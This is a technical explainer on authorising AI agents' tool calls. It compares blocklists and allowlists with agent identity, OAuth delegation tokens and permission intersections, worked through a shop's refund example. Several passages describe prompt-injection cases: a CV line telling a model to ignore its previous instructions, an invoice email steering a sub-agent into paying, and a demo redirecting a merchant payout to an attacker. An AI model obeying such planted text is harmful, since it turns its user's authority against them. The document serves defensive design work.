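# Identity-based and policy-based authorisation for AI agent actions, compared with blocklists

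## What must be decided when an AI agent calls a tool

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is ordinary software that a developer has made available to the model, such as a database query, a function that sends email or a payment interface. Companies use agents to answer customers, compile reports and move money, which gives the agents some power over records or funds. Authorisation is the decision whether to allow a particular action. For an agent, something outside the model has to make that decision for each call before the call takes effect.

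The simplest way to decide whether to allow a tool call is to use a blocklist, also called a denylist, which is a list of forbidden calls or patterns. Any call that does not match the list is allowed. A blocklist checks only the call itself. More elaborate systems also check which agent is calling, for whom, for what task, and whether an outsider's text prompted the call. Collecting this extra information takes effort, and whether the effort is worthwhile depends largely on how often one call should be allowed and another with the same text blocked.

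### From text to effect

A language model only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes tool use as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and their arguments, the model emits a structured request, and the developer's own code runs the operation. (For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers.) According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request for an ordinary tool consists of an identifier, the tool's name and an object holding the arguments. A request for a refund might look like `issue_refund(order=881, amount=120)`. The application reads the name and arguments, runs the function, and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

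The application can still decline a tool call after the agent requests it and before it takes effect. But the request doesn't record who set the agent to work, what job the agent was doing, or what it had just read. If the decision depends on those facts, the application has to get them from somewhere else.

Suppose a staff member at an online shop types "please refund order 881". The model picks the refund tool and fills in the amount. The shop's application holds the secret key for the payment account. A payment company receives the request, recognises the key and moves the money. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that the requester, the chooser of the action, the holder of the credential and the receiving service may all be different parties. This mattered less in older software, where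 a staff member clicked a refund button, a programmer had already fixed what the button did, and the server checked whether that person's login permitted refunds. With an agent, a model's interpretation of a sentence replaces the button. The payment company can verify the key, but that only confirms that the request came from the shop.

### The vocabulary of access control

Computer security distinguished authentication from authorisation long before AI agents existed. Authentication means verifying who or what is making a request; NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, refers to the identity of "a user, process, or device". Authorisation is a separate step, which one of the definitions in NIST's *authorization* entry describes as checking that a specific entity has approval for the action it requests. A valid token can establish that a reporting agent is making a call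 without establishing that the agent is allowed to issue refunds.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. For agents, it helps to apply the term to any party whose authority counts in the decision, whether a person, an organisation, an agent or a service. Surapani and colleagues arrange these parties in five layers: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the tools. Legitimate authority starts with the human, though the organisation's rules may forbid what the human asks for.

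A policy is a set of rules, kept outside the model, that maps facts about a request to a verdict: allow, refuse, or hold for a person to decide. The policy engine evaluates the rules and returns the verdict. The enforcement point intercepts the call and carries out the verdict. NIST's *Glossary* also separates deciding from enforcing. Much of the difficulty with agents is in supplying the engine with these facts, which the *Glossary* assigns to another component, the policy information point.

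None of this machinery helps if a call can reach the tool by another road. Every relevant call has to pass through the enforcement point, a requirement that security engineers call complete mediation. (They can put that point in several places between the model and the service, and the facts available differ from place to place.)

Every policy also needs a default for requests that no rule mentions. Default permit allows them, and default deny refuses them. A blocklist is default permit with exceptions. An allowlist is a list of permitted calls or patterns, and the system refuses anything else or sends it to a person. NIST describes allowlisting as "default deny all or allow by exception". Someone will probably complain the same day if an allowlist omits a legitimate call, but a harmful call missing from a blocklist has no visible effect until an agent makes it. An allowlist that covers only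 the text of calls still gives identical calls identical answers, as a blocklist does.

An authorisation decision has to cover the arguments of each tool call, as well as which tools the agent has. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let the developer choose an agent's tools, but none of them, by default, checks the argument values of each call against a policy before running it. Checking an argument's type is not enough, because an attacker's account number is as well formed as the merchant's. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, Mellafe Zuvic passed LangChain's normal dispatch code a fixed model output that switched a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the switch went through. The audit does not present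 this as a bug in the toolkits. Developers can add the missing check themselves, but an agent will run without it.

How the old terms should apply to agents is partly unsettled. In February 2026, NIST's draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked industry how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and how to handle an agent that acts on behalf of someone else.

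### The confused deputy

A valid credential is not enough to establish that an action should be allowed, and this problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler (the program that translates users' code) and its billing records in a directory named SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

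Every check in this story succeeded. The user had the right to run the compiler and to name an output file, and the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. The system had no way to express whether the compiler was making this write under its own authority, which it held to record statistics, or under the user's.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to want them. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but that would leave other sensitive files exposed and require changing the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare then added a system call that let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, which worked until some applications needed more than two.

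Hardy favours solving this with a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler such a reference with the request. A user with no right to the billing file has no reference to pass, and the compiler never needs to examine a file name.

An agent is a deputy in the same sense. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes it as using privileges on the user's behalf, so that manipulation that once would have led to a wrong sentence now leads to a wrong action.

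### Prompt injection as borrowed authority

Prompt injection is the usual way to confuse this kind of deputy. An attacker places text in content that an agent will read, and the agent follows the text as an instruction. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

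Databases once had a similar weakness, which developers learned to fix by passing data in a form that the database can never execute. Prompts have no equivalent fix, because a language model predicts what comes next from all the text it receives, regardless of who wrote each part. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model the best they can do may be to limit the damage. In the worst case, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. The article's main advice is to constrain the system's actions with safeguards that contain no language model.

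Surapani and colleagues describe a user who authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One of the messages contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the job to a finance sub-agent, but the read-only limit is lost in the handoff. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. The attacker has no authority at any stage and needs none, because the agents act on the email's request with the user's authority. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, similarly defines the agent's version of the confused deputy as legitimate authority that injected content turns toward the attacker's goal.

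There is some evidence that better models resist injected instructions more often. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60% of trials on average, the 15 flagship models in 19%, and one flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never did. The test counted attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts. Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to resist injection helps, but still want the decision made outside the model. A model that usually resists may still fail when an attacker tries again, and its refusal leaves no record of which rule applied.

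Even a model that is very resistant to prompt injection would face a further difficulty, because an authorised user may want the agent to follow instructions in an email. For this reason, Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, object to definitions of prompt injection that count any instruction found in data. For example, a staff member might tell an agent to read a customer's email and do what the customer asks, up to some limit.

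### Four identical requests

The online shop can serve as a test case. It runs a refunds agent, which handles refund cases and also contributes figures to a monthly report, and a reporting agent, which compiles statistics. On four occasions, an agent makes exactly the same call, `issue_refund(order=881, amount=120)`.

| Request | Agent | Work in progress | What led to the call | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
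| 1 | Refunds agent | Refund case 881 | A staff member asked for the refund | Allow |
| 2 | Reporting agent | Makes no difference | Makes no difference | Refuse |
| 3 | Refunds agent | Monthly report job | Makes no difference | Refuse |
| 4 | Refunds agent | Refund case 881 | Staff asked only for a summary; a customer's email told the agent to pay | Refuse |

Request 2 fails because the reporting agent's role does not include making payments to customers. In request 3, the right agent makes the call but in the wrong workflow, because compiling a report involves no payments. A workflow is the business process a call belongs to, including its stage, approvals and limits. A model that misreads its task could produce either request without an attacker.

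Request 4 is awkward because the agent, case, order and amount all match request 1. It differs in what the staff member asked for and in the call's provenance, the record of where the content behind it came from. The customer may be honest and the shop may owe the 120, but the verdict is still to refuse because nobody with the authority to approve the refund has done so.

Siu and colleagues give this kind of case a formal shape. In their example the action is deleting a file, and the same words are routine cleanup in one setting and sabotage in another. They define the context of an action at step *t* as

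*C*ₜ = (*p*, *Tr*ₜ₋₁, *M*ₜ, *E*ₜ, *S*ₐᵤₜₕ,ₜ, *G*)

Here *p* is the user's prompt, *Tr* the sequence of actions and results so far, *M* the agent's memory, *E* the state of the surrounding systems, *S*ₐᵤₜₕ the set of sources with a verified identity at that moment, and *G* a graph of which source may access which. Because an action's security depends on this context as well as on the action itself, inspecting the action alone cannot establish whether it is secure.

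The shop's requests fit this scheme fairly well. Request 2 fails on *G* if the graph contains no link from the reporting agent to the refund tool. Request 3 differs from request 1 in *p*, the prompt that began the work. Request 4 also differs in *p*, and its *Tr* contains an email from someone outside *S*ₐᵤₜₕ. The definition does not provide a way to find out which input caused a call. Siu and colleagues represent that step by an idealised function and say that a perfect implementation may not exist.

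A check that reads only the call must give all four requests the same answer. The following sections start from that check and add one kind of fact at a time: first the agent's identity and the person it acts for, then the workflow, then the origin of the content that led to the call. They show how many of the four verdicts are still wrong at each step.

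## Blocklists: what they check and what they cannot tell apart

A blocklist compares the name and arguments of each proposed tool call with stored patterns. Coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a developer's computer, provide the best-documented examples because their makers publish how the matching works.

### Three lists and their order

Coding agents usually combine a blocklist with a list of calls that can run without approval and a list of calls that need the user's approval first. When a call matches more than one list, the outcome depends on the order in which the program checks the lists.

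In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule is a tool's name, optionally followed by a pattern in parentheses. Bash is the tool that runs shell commands, so the rule `Bash(git push *)` covers shell commands that begin with `git push`, which uploads code to a shared server. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first matching rule applies, even if a later one is more specific. A developer who denies every command for Amazon's cloud service therefore can't make an exception for the harmless one that lists stored files.

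A deny rule that consists only of a tool's name removes the tool from the model's input, so the model is not told the tool is available. A deny rule with a pattern leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them. In both cases the program enforces the rule, whereas written instructions only influence what the model attempts.

Each deny or ask rule can also test a single argument of a call. The argument's value must match exactly or fit a wildcard, and the rule never matches if the model omits the argument. Two deny rules block any call that matches either one, so a developer can't use them to forbid only a particular combination of values. The rules also can't express a numeric limit such as "no refund above 500". To enforce one, a developer can write a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before a tool call.

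If no rule matches a call, the outcome depends on the mode the user has chosen. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user about most such calls, and in auto mode a classifier reviews them instead. Another mode refuses any call that would otherwise need a prompt, and another runs those calls without prompting. The same deny list therefore adds little in the mode that refuses by default, but is almost the only protection in the mode that skips prompts.

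OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar scheme for deciding which commands can run outside its sandbox, an operating-system restriction on the files and network connections a program can reach. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a rule specifies the first words of a command and one of three decisions: allow, prompt or forbidden. If several rules match, the most restrictive decision applies. Codex splits a simple chain of commands into its parts and checks each part separately. A rule can also include a reason, which Codex may show to the user, and examples of commands it should and shouldn't match. Codex checks those examples when it loads the file, which catches some mistakes before the rule takes effect.

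Docker's software for building agents also has the three lists, but it checks them in the order deny, allow, ask. If a developer allows all `git` commands and puts `git push` on the ask list, Claude Code and Codex would ask before a push, but Docker's agent can push without asking because the allow list matches first. Anyone who copies a list from one product to another has to check the order as well as the patterns.

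### Calls that nobody thought of

A blocklist pattern describes how a call looks, but the harm depends on what the call does. If whoever wrote the list overlooked a way to cause a harm, the list lets it through. MITRE's standard public catalogue of software weaknesses has had an entry for this problem since 2006. The entry, *CWE-184*, describes a protection mechanism that relies on an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. Its recorded cases now include an AI agent platform in which such a gap could let an attacker run operating-system commands.

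MITRE, the non-profit organisation that maintains the catalogue, advises developers not to rely on these lists alone, but to use them to detect suspicious activity alongside other protections, such as a list of acceptable inputs. Testing can make a list seem safer than it is, because the list may stop commonly used manipulations but miss a slight variation. Anthropic says that a deny rule for a shell command in its own product covers the form in which the model usually writes the command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends the sandbox for restrictions that must hold however the model phrases the command.

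*One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) tested 1,709 real blocklists for coding agents and found that 69.0% to 98.6% were incomplete, depending on which of seven kinds of file operation they were meant to stop.

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial recommends default deny for this situation, which it calls fail-safe defaults, and credits the principle to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. They argue that the designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and that the default decides what happens to those objects. A conservative design therefore requires a reason to grant each access, rather than a reason to refuse it. Suppose the online shop blocks `issue_refund` while it audits its accounts, and a developer then adds a tool that grants store credit. The blocklist permits the new tool immediately, although nobody has decided to allow it.

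Gaps in a blocklist are probably a smaller problem for the shop's agent than for a coding agent. A shell accepts a huge range of commands, whereas the refund tool takes an order number and an amount. With enough work, someone could perhaps write a complete blocklist for a handful of narrow tools. Even a list with gaps may catch the mistakes an agent usually makes.

### A perfect list and four identical requests

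Suppose someone has done that work, and every call text that belongs on the shop's list is on it. The list would still get some of the four refund requests wrong. Call their shared text *x*, and let *f* be the function that the list computes, which takes the text of a call and returns a verdict. A function returns one output for one input, so

verdict on request 1 = verdict on request 2 = verdict on request 3 = verdict on request 4 = *f*(*x*)

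Only request 1 should go ahead. If *f*(*x*) is "allow", the shop makes three wrongful payments, and if it is "refuse", the shop turns down the one refund a staff member wanted. Adding rules doesn't help, because *x* would still be either on the list or off it.

The proof holds however *f* works, so it covers a list of ten patterns, a list of ten million, and a language model that reads only the call. It also covers an allowlist of call texts, which is another function from texts to verdicts, and any combination of blocklists and allowlists applied in a fixed order. An allowlist handles unforeseen texts better than a blocklist does, but *x* is not an unforeseen text. Randomising the verdict doesn't help either. A check that allows *x* with probability *p* makes 3*p* wrongful allowances and 1 − *p* wrongful refusals on average, so changing *p* reduces one kind of error only by increasing the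 other.

Asking the user might look like a way out. If the shop sends all four requests to a staff member, the software makes no mistake of its own. But the staff member gets the same prompt four times. If the prompt shows only the call, the staff member is no better placed than the list. If they remember who asked for the refund and why, they can answer correctly, but then the verdict rests on facts from outside the call. (People who get many such prompts also tend to approve them without looking.)

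Adding the missing facts to the call, for instance in an argument that names the agent, would make the texts differ, but the argument is useful only if software outside the model fills it in and makes it verifiable. Otherwise the model writes it, and a model that has misread its task or followed an attacker's email can write any name. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of identity standards for agents, lists the lack of such verification among the failings of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. A call under that protocol carries no verifiable link to the user's consent, the policy decision or the chain of principals that justified it.

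The shop could also give each agent its own list and forbid refunds only on the reporting agent's list. This gets request 2 right because whoever installed the lists made the verdict depend on the calling agent's identity. Requests 3 and 4 come from the refunds agent, so they still go through.

How much all this costs depends on how mixed the calls behind a given text are. Let *q* be the share of calls with that text that ought to go ahead, *a* the cost of wrongly allowing a call, and *b* the cost of wrongly refusing one. A check that always allows the text costs (1 − *q*)*a* per call on average, and a check that always refuses it costs *qb*. The lowest cost that any check of the text alone can reach is therefore

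min((1 − *q*)*a*, *qb*)

This is zero if every call with the text should get the same verdict, so that *q* is 0 or 1. Suppose 1,000 refund calls of 120 each differ only in their order numbers, which give a list no basis for treating them differently. If 990 are proper, a list that allows them all loses 1,200 on the other ten, and a list that refuses them all turns away 990 customers. A shop might reasonably accept the loss of 1,200. But that assumes *q* stays constant, and an attacker who discovers that such calls go through has good reason to cause more of them.

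### How often the circumstances decide

The four refund requests are invented, but developers often want rules of this kind. Claude Code users can write instructions for it, including security rules, in a file called CLAUDE.md. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 of these files from public repositories and estimated how many of their security rules Claude Code's built-in controls could enforce without extra code. To count, a control had to cover the whole rule: the action, its target, the condition that makes the action wrong, and who must approve it. A language model classified 4,661 candidate passages and marked 870 as security rules. Two security practitioners independently checked a sample of 180 passages.

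By the strictest standard, only 4.4% of the rules had a matching control (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.7%). Looser standards gave about 14 to 17%. One rule that matched was a plain ban on running a particular command. One that didn't match allowed publishing a software package only when cutting a release, so the verdict depends on the workflow, as in request 3. Another developer allowed only the user to merge into the main branch, so the verdict depends on who is acting. Yan writes that for conditions like these, a deny or ask rule either fires every time or "cannot separate the allowed case from the forbidden one".

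Some of the remaining 95.6% of rules failed for reasons other than the limits of checking call text, so that figure is not the share that no such check could enforce. For example, Claude Code's permission rules can't inspect a file for passwords, but a separate scanner could. The files also came mostly from recent and little-known projects, and a team may enforce a rule by means that don't appear in the file. Still, the language model found a matching control for 31.5% of the rules about destructive commands and only 6.9% of those about authorisation and approval. That is roughly the difference one would expect if rules about authorisation and approval depend more on circumstances, though the model's sorting of rules into groups agreed only moderately with a human's.

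Whether an action should be blocked can also depend on the user. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, give the example of a rule that stops an agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. The rule blocks a traveller who wants to book through a specialist agency, but it is too lax for someone who never wants to share the details. A single list for all users cannot suit both. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed systems that let users set their own permissions, and found that commercial agents often fall back on frequent prompts to the user.

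Even a call that only reads data may need to be allowed for one task and blocked for another. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes an agent with permission to read email, which it might use to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. The call that opens the mailbox can be the same in both cases. Surapani and colleagues argue that a check on a tool call has to establish whose authority the agent is exercising, for what task, through which chain of delegation and against which service. The text of a refund call identifies only the service.

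### What blocklists are good for

Blocklists still have advantages. A blocklist checks only what is in the call, so the developer doesn't need to build an identity system or keep track of tasks. A short list takes minutes to write, and a colleague can review it line by line.

A blocklist also rarely obstructs new work. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, makes this point about its service control policies (SCPs), which limit what all the accounts in an organisation may do. Deny rules are usually shorter than a list of permitted services and need less maintenance, because nobody has to update them when AWS launches a new service. They are convenient because anything not listed is allowed, but this also lets unforeseen calls through. AWS's *Strategies for using SCPs* therefore also describes the opposite arrangement, in which an organisation permits only a fixed set of services until someone adds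 more.

Blocklists suit absolute bans well. If no agent should ever make a certain call, for anyone or for any purpose, then *q* is 0 and a check of the text loses nothing by ignoring the circumstances. AWS gives the example of a rule that an administrator attaches at the top of an organisation to stop any account below from leaving it. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code recommends centrally managed deny rules for files that the agent should never touch, since users can't lift them. According to Anthropic's documentation, in personal set-ups with neither managed settings nor a team or enterprise login, an extension that the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule would refuse. A richer policy can also contain absolute bans, as rules that override every permission.

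A project can ban an action outright even if other projects allow it. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a social science study, includes settings that let Claude Code run shell commands and edit files without manual approval but deny it access to the web and to files that usually hold secret keys. The settings block all web searches, so nobody had to work out which ones were legitimate. They also turn on the sandbox, so the restriction doesn't depend on the blocklist alone.

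Blocklists are also a reasonable protection against accidents, because an agent that makes a familiar mistake will probably use a familiar command, whereas an attacker can look for one that the list omits. A lecture at the University of Texas at Austin shows a personal configuration with about 20 deny rules as "accident guardrails" against well-known disasters such as erasing a disk. The lecturer otherwise lets the agent run commands freely, but keeps copies of all important work elsewhere and reviews the agent's changes. He or she advises students not to start with such a loose configuration, because the list can't block what it doesn't match.

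In an emergency, a blocklist can be better than a more discerning system. Suppose the payment company starts paying every refund twice. Until someone repairs the fault, a single rule against `issue_refund` correctly blocks all four of the shop's requests, including the staff member's. Such a rule has to take effect quickly. In Claude Code, a rule that the user adds while the agent is working applies from the next tool call. In earlier versions, it applied only after the agent had finished its turn. OpenAI's instructions for Codex tell the user to restart the program after adding a rule, so adding one is a slower way to stop an agent that is already running.

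Companies with more elaborate controls use lists as one layer among several. OpenAI (2026) describes its controls for Codex on employees' computers. The network policy allows expected websites, blocks a few unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Command rules let engineers' agents perform common harmless operations outside the sandbox without approval, and other rules can block dangerous commands or hold them for review. A command that matches no rule and needs to leave the sandbox goes to a person or an automatic reviewer, so a gap in the list doesn't lead directly to harm. The automatic reviewer sees the recent context as well as the planned action.

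A blocklist is enough when the text of a call shows whether it should run, and when any call the list misses would do little harm or face another safeguard. Both conditions are easier to meet with a narrow tool than with a general-purpose one such as a shell. The shop could safely use a list to stop its agents from changing the bank account that receives its income, if only one tool can make the change and no agent ever has a reason to call it. A list is not enough for refunds, because the shop wants to allow a call from its refunds agent but refuse the same call from its reporting agent.

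## Agent identity and acting on someone's behalf

To allow the refunds agent's call and refuse the reporting agent's, the shop has to give each agent an identity that the model can't write and the receiving service can verify.

Large companies already give ordinary programs, such as web servers and nightly jobs, identities so that they can authenticate to other programs without a person typing a password. Engineers call a running program of this kind a workload. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) treats an agent as a workload that consults a language model, and explains how to identify it with existing standards. The document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its six authors include employees of AWS, Okta and OpenAI.

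### From registration to a checked call

The process starts when someone registers the agent. Surapani and colleagues would record a unique identifier, an owner, and the users, environments and tools the agent may work with. They would also record details that an ordinary program lacks, such as the model it runs on, the authority of its system prompt and its right to create sub-agents. The shop might register `spiffe://shop.example/agents/refunds` and `spiffe://shop.example/agents/reporting`. These identifiers follow SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely used set of specifications for identifying workloads.

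An identifier is not a secret, so any program could present the refunds agent's identifier as its own. The real agent therefore needs a credential, which ties the identifier to a cryptographic key that only the agent's program holds. Surapani and colleagues describe a "bootstrap paradox": a program that has just started has no credential to prove that it should get one. Storing a password in the program would not help much, since someone could copy the password. Instead, a provisioning service collects facts about the program from the platform it runs on, such as its software, machine and configuration. If the facts match the shop's policy, the service issues the credential. SPIFFE implementations work this way, and the big cloud platforms have equivalents for the programs they host.

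The credential should expire soon after it is issued. The provisioning service renews it automatically and can repeat the checks each time. Kasselman and colleagues reject the common alternative, a static API key. Such a key is a secret string that usually stays valid for a long time, works for anyone who has it and doesn't identify the caller.

The agent's program uses its credential to obtain an access token from an authorisation server, which decides what access to grant. The token is a signed record of who is calling, which service the token is for, what kinds of operation it covers and when it expires. The program sends the token with the refund call. The receiving service verifies the signature and expiry time, checks that the token is for this service, and uses the caller's identity in deciding whether to allow the call.

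Anyone who finds an ordinary token in a log file can use it until it expires. To prevent this, the agent's program can also sign each request with its private key. If the signature covers the content of the request, nobody can change an amount from 120 to 1,200 in transit without invalidating the signature. Alternatively, both ends can authenticate when they open an encrypted connection, but the agent's identity is lost if a proxy between them replaces that connection with a new one.

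The model takes no part in this. It emits `issue_refund(order=881, amount=120)` as before, and the surrounding program adds the token. Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model any access to credentials, because an attacker could use prompt injection to make it disclose them. If the reporting agent's model adds an argument such as `agent="refunds"`, the receiving service should ignore that argument and rely on the token.

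### The agent's own authority and the user's

An agent does not always act on a particular person's behalf. When the reporting agent compiles statistics at night, it can authenticate as itself and receive a token that covers only its own permissions. When a staff member asks for a refund, the agent acts for that person, and its request to the payment service needs to identify both of them.

An agent usually gets permission to act on a staff member's behalf through OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. The agent's program sends the staff member's browser to the authorisation server, where the staff member logs in and approves the access the agent requested. The server returns a one-time code to the program through the browser. To exchange the code for a token, the program authenticates with its own credential, so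 the server verifies the agent separately from the person.

The refunds agent shouldn't use its own authority for everything, even though that would be simpler, because a warehouse worker with no right to issue refunds could then get one by asking the agent. This is the confused deputy problem again. Using a person's authority for everything would mean keeping a staff member's access open for the nightly job while they are asleep.

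A program that holds a token for one service often needs another token for the next service. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the IETF standard also known as RFC 8693, define how to swap one for the other. They distinguish impersonation from delegation. With impersonation, the new token identifies only the user, and the service can't tell the agent from the user. With delegation, the token identifies both. A delegated token for the shop might contain:

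```
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.shop.example",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "orders.read email.read refunds.issue",
  "sub": "staff-17",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://shop.example/agents/refunds" }
}
```

Here `iss` is the server that issued the token, `aud` the service it is for, `exp` the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, and `scope` the kinds of operation it covers. The outer `sub`, short for subject, is the staff member, and `act`, short for actor, identifies the agent acting for them. To get such a token, the agent's program sends the authorisation server one token representing the staff member and another representing the agent. If it sends only the staff member's token, the result can only be impersonation. The staff member's token can also contain a `may_act` entry, which identifies a party that may act for them, so the server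 can reject other agents.

The outcome of request 2 depends on this distinction. Suppose the reporting agent holds an impersonation token for a staff member who may issue refunds. The payment service receives a valid token for an authorised person, so the token gives it no reason to refuse. With a delegated token, the `act` entry contains the reporting agent's identifier, and a rule can use that identifier to refuse the refund.

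Tokens don't always identify the agent in the same place. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent's identifier in an entry called `client_id`, which OAuth already uses for the application that requested the token. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, another IETF draft, McGuinness (2026) writes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. A payment service that checks only `act` could treat an agent's call as the staff member's own.

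### Effective permission as an intersection

Identifying both parties doesn't yet determine what they may do together. The cautious rule is that a call needs the permission of everyone involved. Let *U* be the set of things the user may do, *A* the set of things the agent may do, and *D* the set of things the user has delegated to the agent. The effective permission is

*E* = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *D*

Suppose the shop's sets are as follows:

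- *U* = {read orders, read email, issue refunds, send vouchers, change prices}
- *A* = {read orders, read email, issue refunds, send vouchers, read sales figures}
- *D* = {read orders, read email, issue refunds, change prices}

Then *E* = {read orders, read email, issue refunds}. The agent can't send vouchers, because the staff member didn't delegate that. It can't change prices, even though the staff member tried to delegate that, because changing prices isn't part of a refunds agent's job. The staff member also can't use the agent to see sales figures that the shop doesn't let them see.

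The reporting agent's own set might be {read orders, read sales figures}. Its intersection with the same *U* and *D* is {read orders}. No staff member can add refunds to that intersection by delegating more, so request 2 fails even if the staff member would have approved it.

Limits on amounts combine in the same way. If the staff member may refund up to 500, the agent up to 200, and the delegation covers refunds up to 150, the effective limit is 150.

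The intersection rule has reasonable exceptions. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) describes a file server that lets a trusted machine read a program file that the user may run but not read. The machine needs to read the file to run it, and the server's owner trusts the machine not to show it to the user. The user and the machine together can therefore do something that the user can't do alone. The shop might similarly want its refunds agent to consult a fraud score that staff can't see. But the file server's owner can trust the machine because it runs fixed code, whereas a language model that has read the fraud score might reveal it to a staff member who asks cleverly. It is safer for an ordinary program to read the score and return only "proceed" or "hold" to the agent.

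### Chains of agents

Agents also delegate to other agents. The refunds agent might start a sub-agent to look up an order, and the sub-agent might call a tool that is itself an agent. More than thirty years ago, Abadi and colleagues devised a notation for chains of delegation between users and machines.

Call the staff member *S*, the refunds agent *R* and the lookup sub-agent *L*. If *R* makes a request in the staff member's name, the calculus calls the requester "*R* quoting *S*", written *R*|*S*. Anyone can quote anyone, so this is weak evidence. If *S* has also signed a certificate that delegates authority to *R*, the requester becomes the stronger principal "*R* for *S*". The receiving service reasons as follows, where *r* is the request:

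((*R*|*S*) says *r*) ∧ (*R* serves *S*) ⊃ (*R* for *S*) says *r*

"*R* serves *S*" means that *R* is a delegate of *S*, and ⊃ means "implies". The service then checks whether *R* for *S* is on the list of principals it trusts with the request. The agent acting for the staff member is a different principal from either of them alone, so the shop can trust the pair with something it wouldn't trust the agent to do alone.

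When *R* delegates in turn, the sub-agent becomes *L* for (*R* for *S*). This differs from (*L* for *R*) for *S*, where the sub-agent need not have checked any evidence that *R* is a delegate of *S*, or even that *S* exists. In the calculus, *L* for (*R* for *S*) is therefore at least as powerful as (*L* for *R*) for *S*, and the converse doesn't hold.

What *R* for *S* may do depends on the access lists, so the notation alone does not reduce authority. Abadi and colleagues conclude that the meaning of delegation is "a matter of policy or convention". In their scheme, a delegator limits a delegation by first adopting a weaker role. For example, a staff member who normally also manages prices could delegate as a refund clerk, which makes the agent *R* for (*S* as Clerk). Howell and Kotz, in *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains*, extended the calculus so that each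 delegation in a chain can have its own restriction.

With the intersection rule applied at every hop, the permissions after hop *i* are

*E*ᵢ = *E*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *A*ᵢ ∩ *D*ᵢ, with *E*₀ = *U*

Here *A*ᵢ is what the agent at hop *i* may do and *D*ᵢ is what the previous party delegated to it. Each *E*ᵢ is a subset of the one before, so authority never grows from one hop to the next. The refunds agent starts with *E*₁ = {read orders, read email, issue refunds}. If the lookup sub-agent may only read orders and stock levels, and the refunds agent delegates only reading orders, then *E*₂ = {read orders}. An attacker who takes complete control of the sub-agent through a customer's message still can't issue a refund with its authority.

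The rule also covers an indirect version of request 2, in which the reporting agent asks the refunds agent to issue the refund. The reporting agent's effective set is {read orders}, so the refunds agent can do no more than read orders when acting for it.

OAuth tokens don't enforce this automatically. Under RFC 8693, a token can record the whole chain by nesting one `act` entry inside another, with the current actor outermost. But the receiving service must base its decision only on the token's top-level entries and the current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only". In the roundabout case, the payment service would receive a token for the staff member with the refunds agent as the current actor, and it could not refuse the request on the grounds that the reporting agent appears earlier in the chain. The authorisation server therefore has to leave `refunds.issue` out of the scope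 when it issues the new token, which RFC 8693 permits but doesn't require.

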